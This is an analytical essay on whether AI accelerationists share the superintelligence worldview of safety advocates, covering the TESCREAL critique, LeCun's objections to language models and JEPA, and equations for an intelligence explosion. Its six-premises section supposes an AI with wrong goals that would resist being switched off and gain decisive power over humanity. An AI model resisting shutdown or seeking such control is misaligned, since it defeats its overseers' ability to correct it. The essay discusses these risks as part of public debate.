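# AI accelerationists who reject the idea of runaway superintelligence

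## The claim that safety advocates and accelerationists share one worldview

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, while superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all of them. Since about 2023, the public argument over both has tended to be between people who want to slow AI development because it might end in catastrophe and people who want to speed it up. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who criticise both sides, think AI safety advocates and accelerationists have inherited the same beliefs about a coming superintelligence and mostly disagree about how likely it is to kill everyone.

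The claim that safety advocates and accelerationists share one worldview fairly describes some accelerationists. It applies much less clearly to others, who want faster AI but think the superintelligence story is largely mistaken.

### The camps

AI safety advocates, whom opponents call "doomers", prioritize preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of them worry most about a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known pessimist among them and has called for a ban on AGI research. Much of the money for this work came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. EA began around 2009 with a focus on global poverty, and many of its members still have little interest in AGI.

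Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with fewer restraints. The group with the most developed philosophy is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which Guillaume Verdon founded under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos". It welcomes rapid AI progress and the spread of intelligence as a cosmic good. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Y Combinator president Garry Tan and the former US official Jim O'Neill among the tech figures whose attention it caught. Some of those listed, including Andreessen, added "e/acc" to their online names or bios. The magazine counts AI safety and effective altruism among the movement's chief adversaries.

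But some people favor policies that would speed up AI without sharing any of Verdon's philosophy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, opposes slowing or regulating AI research, though he does not call himself an accelerationist. The programmer George Hotz and the investor David Sacks, whom President Trump chose as an adviser on AI, also want fewer restraints. Sacks is part of the tech right, a group of investors, founders and officials allied with the Trump administration. These men share something closer to a tool view, in which AI has no aims of its own and stays under the control of those who build and use it.

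Gebru and Torres side with a third group, usually called AI ethics, which focuses on harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased algorithms, exploited data workers, disinformation and environmental damage. To this group, the dispute between safety advocates and accelerationists can look like a distraction.

### How Gebru and Torres build the argument

Gebru and Torres's paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Gebru founded the research institute DAIR, and Torres was a committed member of the movement the paper attacks before turning against it. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they start by asking how AGI became a dominant goal of the AI field. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, says they read the writings of leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on projects and money, and scholarship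 on eugenics and transhumanism. This method is good for tracing influence, but it can't measure how many engineers hold a given belief.

The acronym TESCREAL strings together seven ideologies. The dates below follow the digest of the paper by Globaia, an organisation that publishes visual explainers.

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to re-engineer the species into something "posthuman". The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and the modern movement took shape in the late 1980s.
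- Extropianism was the first organised form of that movement, with a strong libertarian bent. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its institute in 1988.
- Singularitarianism looks forward to the Singularity, a rupture in human history that AI sets off. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous in a 2005 book.
- Cosmism, in the modern version that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, expects humans to merge with machines, spread through space and eventually re-engineer the universe.
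- Rationalism refers here to the community around the website LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to improve human reasoning. Many of its members concluded that AI was the best use of a well-trained mind.
- Effective altruism enters the bundle mainly because of what grew out of it.
- Longtermism is that outgrowth. Its adherents reason that most people who could ever exist will live in the far future, so that our effects on the far future matter more than nearly anything happening now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 digital people.

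Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as one because they share a history and many of the same people. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist active in the Extropian movement, worked closely with Goertzel, had ties to the Rationalists and the effective altruists, and co-founded longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres says the acronym came about from having to list so many affiliations for person after person. Gebru and Torres also trace the history back before the 1980s. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and they regard modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which new technology replaces control over who has children. They find that the earlier preoccupation with IQ and the earlier prejudices are still common in the communities they describe.

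In a 2023 conversation with Torres, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru connected the ideologies to the companies. Goertzel popularised the term AGI, which he got from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a funder of research on existential risk, provided early money for DeepMind. When Google bought DeepMind, Elon Musk and others responded by starting OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff later left over safety and founded Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, then the most famous donor in EA. Gebru described a cycle in which the same circle of people panics about someone else controlling AGI and then builds its own. Her favourite example was Musk, who signed a public letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development while setting up an AI company, xAI.

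Gebru and Torres argue that believing AGI will lead to a posthuman paradise produces both hope and dread, which they call "two sides of the same coin". In this view, an AGI that shares human values could solve every problem, while one that doesn't would, by default, destroy everyone. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* similarly describes optimists and "doomers" as awaiting a single event, the Singularity, and disagreeing about what comes after it. Torres told the Truthdig audience that the movement contains two schools of thought that share a vision of the future but differ in their estimates of the chance that AGI kills everybody.

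Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so the pursuit of AGI produces unsafe products now, whatever it leads to later. They also think that talk of extinction helps companies avoid answering for the harm they have already done. They want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose instead of pursuing AGI.

### Torres on effective accelerationism

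Torres applied the idea to e/acc in a Truthdig essay, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written just after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. Many reporters had described the affair as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. Torres asked readers to picture a map of ideologies, five feet on each side, with effective altruism and accelerationism about an inch apart and AI ethics about three feet from both.

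The essay acknowledges that the two groups differ. Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at zero or close to it, while many longtermists think one could easily happen. Longtermists want governments to regulate AGI projects, whereas accelerationists, who are mostly libertarians, would leave regulation to the market. Longtermists also want to maximise value, roughly the total of good experiences, while Verdon wants civilisation to keep capturing more energy, first from the planet, then the star, then the galaxy. He bases this goal on a speculative theory in physics that life arose because it is good at using up energy. Torres points out that this infers what ought to be from what is the case.

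Despite these differences, the two groups agree on a lot. Both want a huge future population spread across the galaxies, want consciousness to survive and spread, and regard stagnation as a grave danger. Neither is attached to biological bodies. Verdon has said that the two align on quite a few things. The strongest evidence comes from the safety side. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the crisis, has called himself a "doomer" who is basically e/acc about everything except building human-level AI. Yudkowsky's institute began with the stated mission of accelerating towards AI. Torres concludes that their disagreement is a "family dispute".

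In a later piece, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres goes further and calls the worldviews of Yudkowsky and Verdon "identical twins" except on one point. Yudkowsky also wants superintelligence, but only once people know how to give it human values. Verdon would build it now and, according to Torres, would not mind if it replaced humanity. He can hold this view and still put the chance of catastrophe near zero because he judges catastrophe by what happens to conscious life as a whole, which could survive without humans.

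### Whom the claim covers

These texts name people from a fairly narrow world. Jaiswal lists eight wealthy figures who hold the ideologies or share their vision of the future: Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Andreessen, Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Vitalik Buterin. The e/acc essay discusses the accelerationists Verdon and Andreessen. The later piece describes an imaginary party in Silicon Valley whose guests stand for real people, including Kurzweil, Larry Page, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. LeCun, Sacks and Hotz do not appear in Torres's essays or in Jaiswal's and Globaia's lists.

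It is harder to tell how far the claim extends beyond the named people, because the wording shifts. The 2024 paper includes the caveat that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". Its thesis is about what drives the race, and people can join for other reasons. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit. Gebru says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI who now warn of extinction, did not originally belong to the bundle.

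The e/acc essay is less precise. Torres opens it by saying that the visions of accelerationism and EA are "more or less identical", which sounds like a statement about accelerationists in general. But nearly all the evidence that follows is about e/acc, which the essay introduces as one version of accelerationism. Torres's later claim that "nearly everyone" in Silicon Valley holds the worldview is broader still, and no survey supports it.

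Torres has also changed the test for membership. In June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres counted anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList", which allows guilt by association. Under the later test, a person must want to bring posthuman beings into existence, either as our successors or as transformed versions of ourselves. Torres adds that Gebru may read the term differently. The stricter test is fairer to people like LeCun and Sacks because it depends on their beliefs rather than their associations.

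Critics have attacked the idea, some calling it a conspiracy theory, and Torres has replied. One critic, Brennan, accepts in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very quickly, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one such belief as holding the rest.

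### Six premises

That complaint suggests taking the superintelligence view apart. It contains at least six separate claims.

1. Superintelligence is a coherent and reachable thing. Kurzweil believes this. Many researchers don't agree even on what the lesser term, AGI, refers to, as *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out.
2. It is near on current methods. Kokotajlo's stand-in at Torres's party expects the great change by 2027 or shortly after. LeCun says that the industry's concentration on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, is leading it towards a dead end, in an interview that NYU (2026) summarised.
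3. An intelligence explosion is likely. This is the hypothesis, also called fast takeoff, that AI systems will do the research that produces better AI systems, and that this loop of recursive self-improvement will speed itself up until AI far outruns people in a short time. In Torres's illustration, the result towers over us as we tower over a cockroach.
4. Such systems would pursue their own goals and be hard to control. Programmers can switch off an ordinary program that malfunctions and then fix it. A system with the wrong goals, Brennan explains, would not want to be switched off and might act to prevent it.
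5. Superior intelligence gives decisive power. Yudkowsky's warning that a badly built AGI would kill "literally everyone on Earth" depends on this, because a hostile system that people could defeat would be a much smaller problem.
6. The stakes are extinction or a cosmic future. Bostrom's 10^58 digital people are the standard example.

A person can accept one of these premises without accepting the next. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, so he accepts something like the first premise, though he dislikes the term AGI. He rejects the second. Human-level AI could arrive soon without an intelligence explosion if progress depended on slow experiments or the supply of chips. An explosion might produce a brilliant system that does what its owners ask.

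Accelerationists use an argument that separates the fifth premise from the fourth. Torres describes them as wanting 1,000 good AGIs to counteract a dangerous one. Someone who says this accepts that an AGI might go wrong but denies that one rogue system could overpower all the others. A government with an obedient superintelligence might gain decisive power and use it to run a lasting dictatorship, which would be dreadful but would be neither extinction nor a cosmic future.

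A person who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all of them together a chance of about 26%. This is not the chance of danger, because a takeover could happen even if some premises are false. It could happen late, contrary to the second premise, or follow a slow rise in capability, contrary to the third. People can also fear AI without hoping for a posthuman paradise. In Brennan's experience, it is not unusual for effective altruists to worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

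People can be relaxed about superintelligence for different reasons. Verdon expects it and welcomes it, even if humans don't survive, and almost nothing in his quarrel with Yudkowsky requires rejecting any of the six premises. That is why the two look like twins to Torres. Someone who thinks that language models won't lead to superintelligence, that no intelligence explosion is coming, or that machines will keep doing what they are told disagrees with Yudkowsky in a different way, even if they agree with Verdon on every bill. Whether accelerationists and safety advocates share one worldview therefore depends on whether prominent accelerationists reject several of the six premises.

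## Why LeCun thinks language models will not lead to superintelligence

LeCun mainly disputes the second premise, that superintelligence is near on current methods. He doesn't doubt that it will come one day, and he prefers the term "artificial superintelligence" to AGI. Human intelligence is not general, he told Google's James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), since a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit* reports that he told an audience in New Delhi in early 2026 that machines might surpass people in all areas within some audience members' lifetimes, though possibly not within his own. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in April that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced that they were on a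 good path to human-level AI.

This caution comes partly from history. LeCun counts four or five times in 70 years when researchers found a new paradigm and announced that a computer would be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't show what is wrong with language models in particular.

LeCun's technical objections carry weight because he helped invent the neural networks behind modern computer vision, for which he shared the 2018 Turing Award. He also has a commercial interest in being right. After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to build an alternative to language models at a new company, AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

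### Errors that accumulate

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. In *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (Lex Fridman Podcast, March 2024), LeCun compared it to a distracted person answering an easy question without planning the reply.

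LeCun drew a mathematical conclusion from this in 2023, in posts that *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* quotes. Let e be the probability that any new token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If one token in a thousand goes wrong (e = 0.001), an answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, has about a 0.37 probability of being correct. At 10,000 tokens, the probability is about 0.00005. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them.

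The algebra is correct, but how much it matters depends on e. LeCun accepted from the start that training can make e smaller, though never zero. With e = 0.00001, a 10,000-token answer would be correct about 90% of the time. Each tenfold cut in e allows an answer ten times as long at the same reliability, so the formula doesn't set a fixed limit on how long a reliable answer can be.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the formula's assumptions: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption when he spoke to Fridman. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* shows that his slides for a New York University seminar in September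 2025 also state this assumption.

Tokens are not all equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite measurements in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. These key tokens include factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. Grammar and the surrounding words largely settle the rest. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore use two error rates:

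P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, and e_non, the error rate for all other tokens, falls towards zero as the context grows. If a long text contained only 100 key tokens, each with an error rate of 0.001, it would be correct about 90% of the time, however long it became. The weak point is the assumption that k levels off. If key tokens stayed at 9% of the text, a 10,000-token text would contain 900 of them and be correct only about 41% of the time. The probability that a text is correct would then still fall exponentially with length. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k grows more slowly than the text, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on one benchmark.

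Mistakes left in the text can also make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of this, in which the failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t − 1), where q is the rate when everything earlier is correct and c is the harm that earlier mistakes do. The paper offers the model as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data, but there is some evidence for the general pattern. On long repetitive tasks, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy dropped suddenly, typically at lengths of about 10 to 300, even though the models could take in far longer texts. Errors built up faster than they would have if they were independent.

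The most important assumption in LeCun's argument is that models can't recover from mistakes. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats his worry as a real weakness, since a model can't undo an early mistake by itself, and proposes training models to erase their mistakes. Miranda suggests testing the formula against a process with two states, on track and off track, where the model has a chance r of recovering at each step. In the long run, this process is on track r/(r + e) of the time. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, that is about 91%, whether the text has 10,000 tokens or a million.

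To recover from a mistake, a model needs some way to detect it. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can reject a faulty step so that the model tries again. Software tests do much the same for code. Taking the majority answer from several attempts at a question can also help. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from this method on a set of school mathematics problems. Voting doesn't help when a model lacks a fact and gets it wrong every time.

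LeCun knows about these methods. He told Manyika that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second neural network to choose the best, and that computers can check programs and proofs automatically. He calls this a very primitive kind of search and says such systems are "no longer pure LLMs". That may be a fair description, but an argument that applies only to pure language models doesn't refute the second premise, which is about current methods, and those now include search and automatic checking.

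### How much a child sees

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information to teach a machine how the world works. In his Harvard slides, he estimates a language model's training text at 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the child's 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry about 10 bytes per second. That makes 1.1 × 10^15 bytes, about 50 times as much data as the training text. On these figures, a child takes in more data than the training text contains in 300 hours.

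The gap had nearly closed by the 2025 seminar, where LeCun put the child's data at 1.1 × 10^14 bytes and the model's text at 0.9 × 10^14. His estimate for the child had fallen tenfold, while his estimate for the model had more than quadrupled. LeCun still wrote on his slide that the child had seen more data, but the difference was now only about a fifth, which is too small to explain why a child understands the physical world and a language model doesn't.

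Bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gets from data. Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of video. LeCun replied that intelligence can't appear without grounding in some reality, whether physical or simulated, and that people learn most of what they know by interacting with the world. He also answered that video is more redundant than text, but that a system needs this redundancy to learn by filling in missing parts (Le, 2025, *Model Distillation*).

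A comment in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests adding blind and deafblind people to the comparison. They receive much less sensory data than a sighted child and can still become fully intelligent adults, so intelligence can't depend on a huge volume of visual data. LeCun could answer that touch and movement provide the grounding instead, but then interaction with the world is what matters, and the number of bytes is not very informative. The comment also points out that the most advanced models train on images as well as text, so a count of text alone leaves out some of their data.

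### World models and JEPA

LeCun thinks that language models lack a world model, a learned internal model that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the system might take. A system with a world model can compare plans in advance and pick the one that leads closest to its goal. People don't need words to make such predictions, for example when they picture how a water bottle would look on its side. LeCun told Fridman that a machine could probably build a world model by prediction, but most probably not by predicting words.

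LeCun therefore objects to today's AI agents. At Brown he said that almost none of them can predict the outcomes of their own actions, and he considers acting without such predictions bad and possibly dangerous. He told Manyika that extra training doesn't make up for this gap. Developers can pay experts to answer common questions, but there are endless possible questions, and a system that seemed brilliant can fail on a basic one it never trained for.

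Not everyone accepts that language models lack a world model. Fridman suggested that generating text one token at a time could produce something profound if the model behind it were sophisticated enough. LeCun answered that this assumes such a model exists. The Decoder reported a debate in which Adam Brown, a physicist and Google researcher, defended the potential of the current architecture against LeCun.

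To address this, LeCun and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying to train a similar system on video. He called the attempt to learn by reconstructing every pixel a "complete failure". A language model can't predict the next word with certainty, but it can assign a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary. Nobody knows a useful way to do that for all possible video frames. LeCun gives the example of a camera panning around a room. A system might predict that a wall and a light will come into view, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet.

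His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which makes its predictions in a more abstract form. Training works roughly as follows.

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the part of a video that the system can see into a list of numbers called a representation.
2. An encoder does the same for the hidden or future part.
3. Another network, the predictor, tries to work out the second representation from the first, taking account of any action.
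4. Training adjusts the networks to make the prediction error smaller.

The system does not have to reproduce the carpet, so its representation can leave out unpredictable details. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without using the positions of its molecules.

JEPA has its own problem, which researchers call collapse. If the encoder produces the same numbers for every input, the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. LeCun's Harvard slides describe a remedy, VICReg, which adds terms to the training objective. One term keeps each number in the representation varying across inputs, and another reduces duplication among the numbers.

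For longer tasks, LeCun wants several world models stacked in layers. His example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top layer plans to reach the airport and take a flight, and lower layers plan how to get down to the street and hail a taxi. He also expects planning towards explicit objectives to make such systems easier to control.

### What JEPA and AMI Labs have shown

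The best-documented result dates from June 2025, when LeCun was still at Meta. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the abstract of the paper on V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from over a million hours of internet video. Its developers then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a version that predicts the effects of actions. This version controlled robot arms in two laboratories to pick up objects and put them down, although the researchers had collected no data from the robots there. The result supports LeCun's view that a machine can learn something useful about acting in the world by watching it. However, the tasks were simple, and the researchers had to connect V-JEPA 2 to a language model before it could answer questions about videos.

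More recent evidence is mixed. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that preprints from researchers close to LeCun in late May 2026 supported the JEPA approach to training but showed that current models remain brittle. *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026) describes earlier research on moving objects with a robot arm, which Quentin Garrido of AMI Labs presented in October. The arm succeeded 70% of the time when one world model set intermediate goals and another worked out the movements, but never when the system planned the whole task at once.

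The increase from 0% to 70% is good evidence that planning in layers helps, but only weak evidence that AMI Labs is close to a capable household robot, since picking up an object and putting it elsewhere is a small part of clearing a table. Garrido also proposed combining world models with vision-language-action models, which quickly choose a robot's movements from camera images and instructions. Developers usually build these on top of language models, so the proposal would use language models and world models together.

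Errors can also build up in world models, because longer tasks require the system to chain together more predictions. LeCun's objection to language models therefore applies in some form to his own proposal, and JEPA will also need ways to check and correct its predictions.

### LeCun's predictions and what happened

LeCun has said many times what language models can't do, and some of these statements are specific enough to test.

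| Date | Occasion and source | What LeCun said about language models | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Harvard lecture, LeCun | They are not good at reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as calculators and search engines. | Wrong about mathematics and tools, if systems built around language models count. |
| March 2024 | Interview, Lex Fridman Podcast | They "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan". | Hard to reconcile with new proofs and day-long software tasks. |
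| May 2025 | Interview, Language Log | Scaling them up will not be enough to reach human-level AI. | Unresolved, partly because developers have added other methods. |
| September 2025 | NYU seminar, PPC Land | They are "doomed", and nobody can make them factual or controllable. | They still make factual errors, but they also complete long and difficult work. |
| Early 2026 | New Delhi summit, French Tech Journal | They are "mostly information retrieval systems". | Wrong about mathematics. |
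| April 2026 | Brown lecture, Brown University | The industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence is "complete BS". | Unresolved. |

The evidence from mathematics became very strong in late 2026. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

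OpenAI then released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). On December 2 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras covered it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

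This is hard to describe as information retrieval, because nobody had written down the answers, and many experts had expected a different answer on matrix multiplication.

Software is a better test of the error formula. AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and an agent can easily write 100,000 tokens doing so. If e = 0.001 and agents couldn't recover from errors, their chance of success at that length would be less than one in 10^43. The formula therefore predicts their abilities poorly, because they either make errors far less often than that or correct them as they go.

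LeCun had already made an exception for mathematics and software development before the November proofs. At an event in Seoul on October 12, he said that outside those two fields, current AI replays knowledge that people have already built up (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). This was a concession, because his slides had listed mathematics among the weaknesses of language models two and a half years earlier.

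LeCun has two explanations for why coding and mathematics are exceptions. One is that they involve predictable sequences, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). This doesn't fit the new proofs well, since a proof that mathematicians failed to find for decades was not predictable in any ordinary sense. The explanation he gave Manyika, that a computer can check programs and proofs, is more convincing. It explains why models improved so quickly in these fields, and it suggests that progress could be slower where checking an answer takes a long experiment or human judgment.

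LeCun's challenge about the physical world still stands. At the same event, he said that robots struggle with household tasks that a 10-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He also pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a "Level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. His remark in New Delhi that "we don't even have self-driving cars" was an overstatement, because driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities. But the companies behind them needed far more driving data than any teenager does, which supports his point that machines learn physical skills slowly.

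The implications for superintelligence are less clear. LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills very quickly and to do new tasks without training, and by that standard robots and cars are central. But the second premise is about intellectual work, most of which doesn't involve driving or loading a dishwasher. A system could be very bad at housework and still outperform every mathematician, programmer and lawyer. LeCun would probably reply that much intellectual work, including engineering and experimental science, depends on predicting what will happen in the physical world. That is a reasonable argument against expecting language models to master everything soon, but the robot results don't yet show that JEPA would do better.

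His doubts also do not rule out rapid progress in AI itself. The two fields he exempts, mathematics and software, make up a large part of AI research, so language models could help build the systems that replace them.

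## Arguments against an intelligence explosion

AI that helps with AI research will not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. The idea of such an explosion dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at such work could design even better machines. Good thought that an explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, as Salvaggio recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

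Sacks, Hotz and LeCun doubt an intelligence explosion for different reasons. Sacks points to close competition between AI companies, Hotz to the slowness of the physical world, and LeCun to the number of separate advances that human-level AI still needs. Sacks and Hotz also use their arguments against the fifth premise, that superior intelligence gives decisive power.

### When a feedback loop becomes an explosion

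A simple equation helps to compare these arguments:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, k sets the overall pace, and r depends on how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. Better AI can do more research, which raises r, but ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which lowers r.

If r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, and the equation predicts that A becomes infinite on a definite date. That can't happen, so the equation must stop applying before then, but until it does, it describes an explosion. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

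The table starts with A = 1 and uses k = 0.5 per year.

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After one year, the fastest curve is only about 14% above the slowest, so it is hard to tell from early data which curve AI is on. A speed-up wouldn't prove there is an explosion, because a higher k could also cause it. If a new coding tool doubled k while r stayed at 0.5, A would reach 9 instead of 4 by year 4, but each doubling of A would still take longer than the last.

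A second formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, deals with bottlenecks. If AI makes a share p of research work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

total speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of research is automated, making that part 10 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 5.3, and making it 100 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 9.2. The overall speedup can never exceed 10, because the remaining tenth of the work takes as long as before.

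Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one, which many people would call an explosion. The ceiling also rises with p, and at p = 0.99 it is 100. The formula holds only if research always needs the slow tasks in the same proportion, but researchers might find methods that need fewer of them.

Nobody knows the true value of r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the most careful recent estimate. Their co-authors include Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They suppose that AI does all AI research and, for simplicity, that neither computing power nor data holds it back. Their equation is

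dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the work, E grows in proportion to A. The exponent r in the simple equation is then 1 + λ − β. Historical data that Ho and Whitfill gathered on three subfields of AI give average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. (Chan and colleagues use the letter r for the ratio λ/β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

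With r = 1.39, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the previous one. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months and calculate that progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

The uncertainty is very large. The central estimates of λ/β for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and list omissions that could bias the estimates in the opposite direction, such as improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training.

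Even if r is above 1 today, it must eventually fall, because software can't become infinitely efficient. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a software explosion starting with GPT-6 could raise efficiency 100,000-fold before reaching the absolute ceiling, though diminishing returns might end it sooner. That would be about 17 doublings, and Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration requires only about nine. On these rough figures, the ceiling is too far away to prevent an explosion.

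### Sacks on competition

In a post on X in August 2025, Sacks argued that competition between AI companies was evidence against an intelligence explosion. Axios covered the post in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, and Marginal Revolution reproduced it in *David Sacks is correct*. According to Sacks, "doomers" had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he saw that the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing separate strengths in areas such as coding and mathematics. He thought companies couldn't keep overtaking one another if one of them had achieved a rapid take-off.

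Sacks also noted that five major American companies were competing at the frontier, and he expected open-source models to offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between many combinations of humans and AI instead of a single dominant AGI. But Sacks warned that the situation could change because the race was so dynamic, and that the market might concentrate when the investment boom ended.

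Competition was still close in 2026, at least by one measure. Chan and colleagues cite a May analysis by Edwards and Emberson, which found that open models were four months behind the best closed ones.

If an explosion had already happened, the followers would probably have been much further behind. But close competition is weaker evidence that an explosion isn't coming, because a ranking doesn't show how fast everyone is moving. Suppose two companies are both on the r = 1.5 curve in the table, one of them three months behind the other. The leader's AI is about 1.2 times as good as its rival's after one year and 1.3 times as good after two. The gap becomes large only near the end. Three months before the curve becomes infinite, the leader's AI is 4 times as good.

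Safety advocates generally didn't expect a runaway leader by August 2025 either. The best-known forecast of an explosion, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, placed it in 2027. The specialisation that Sacks noticed is also weak evidence against an explosion, since a company would need its models to excel only at AI research to start the self-improvement loop.

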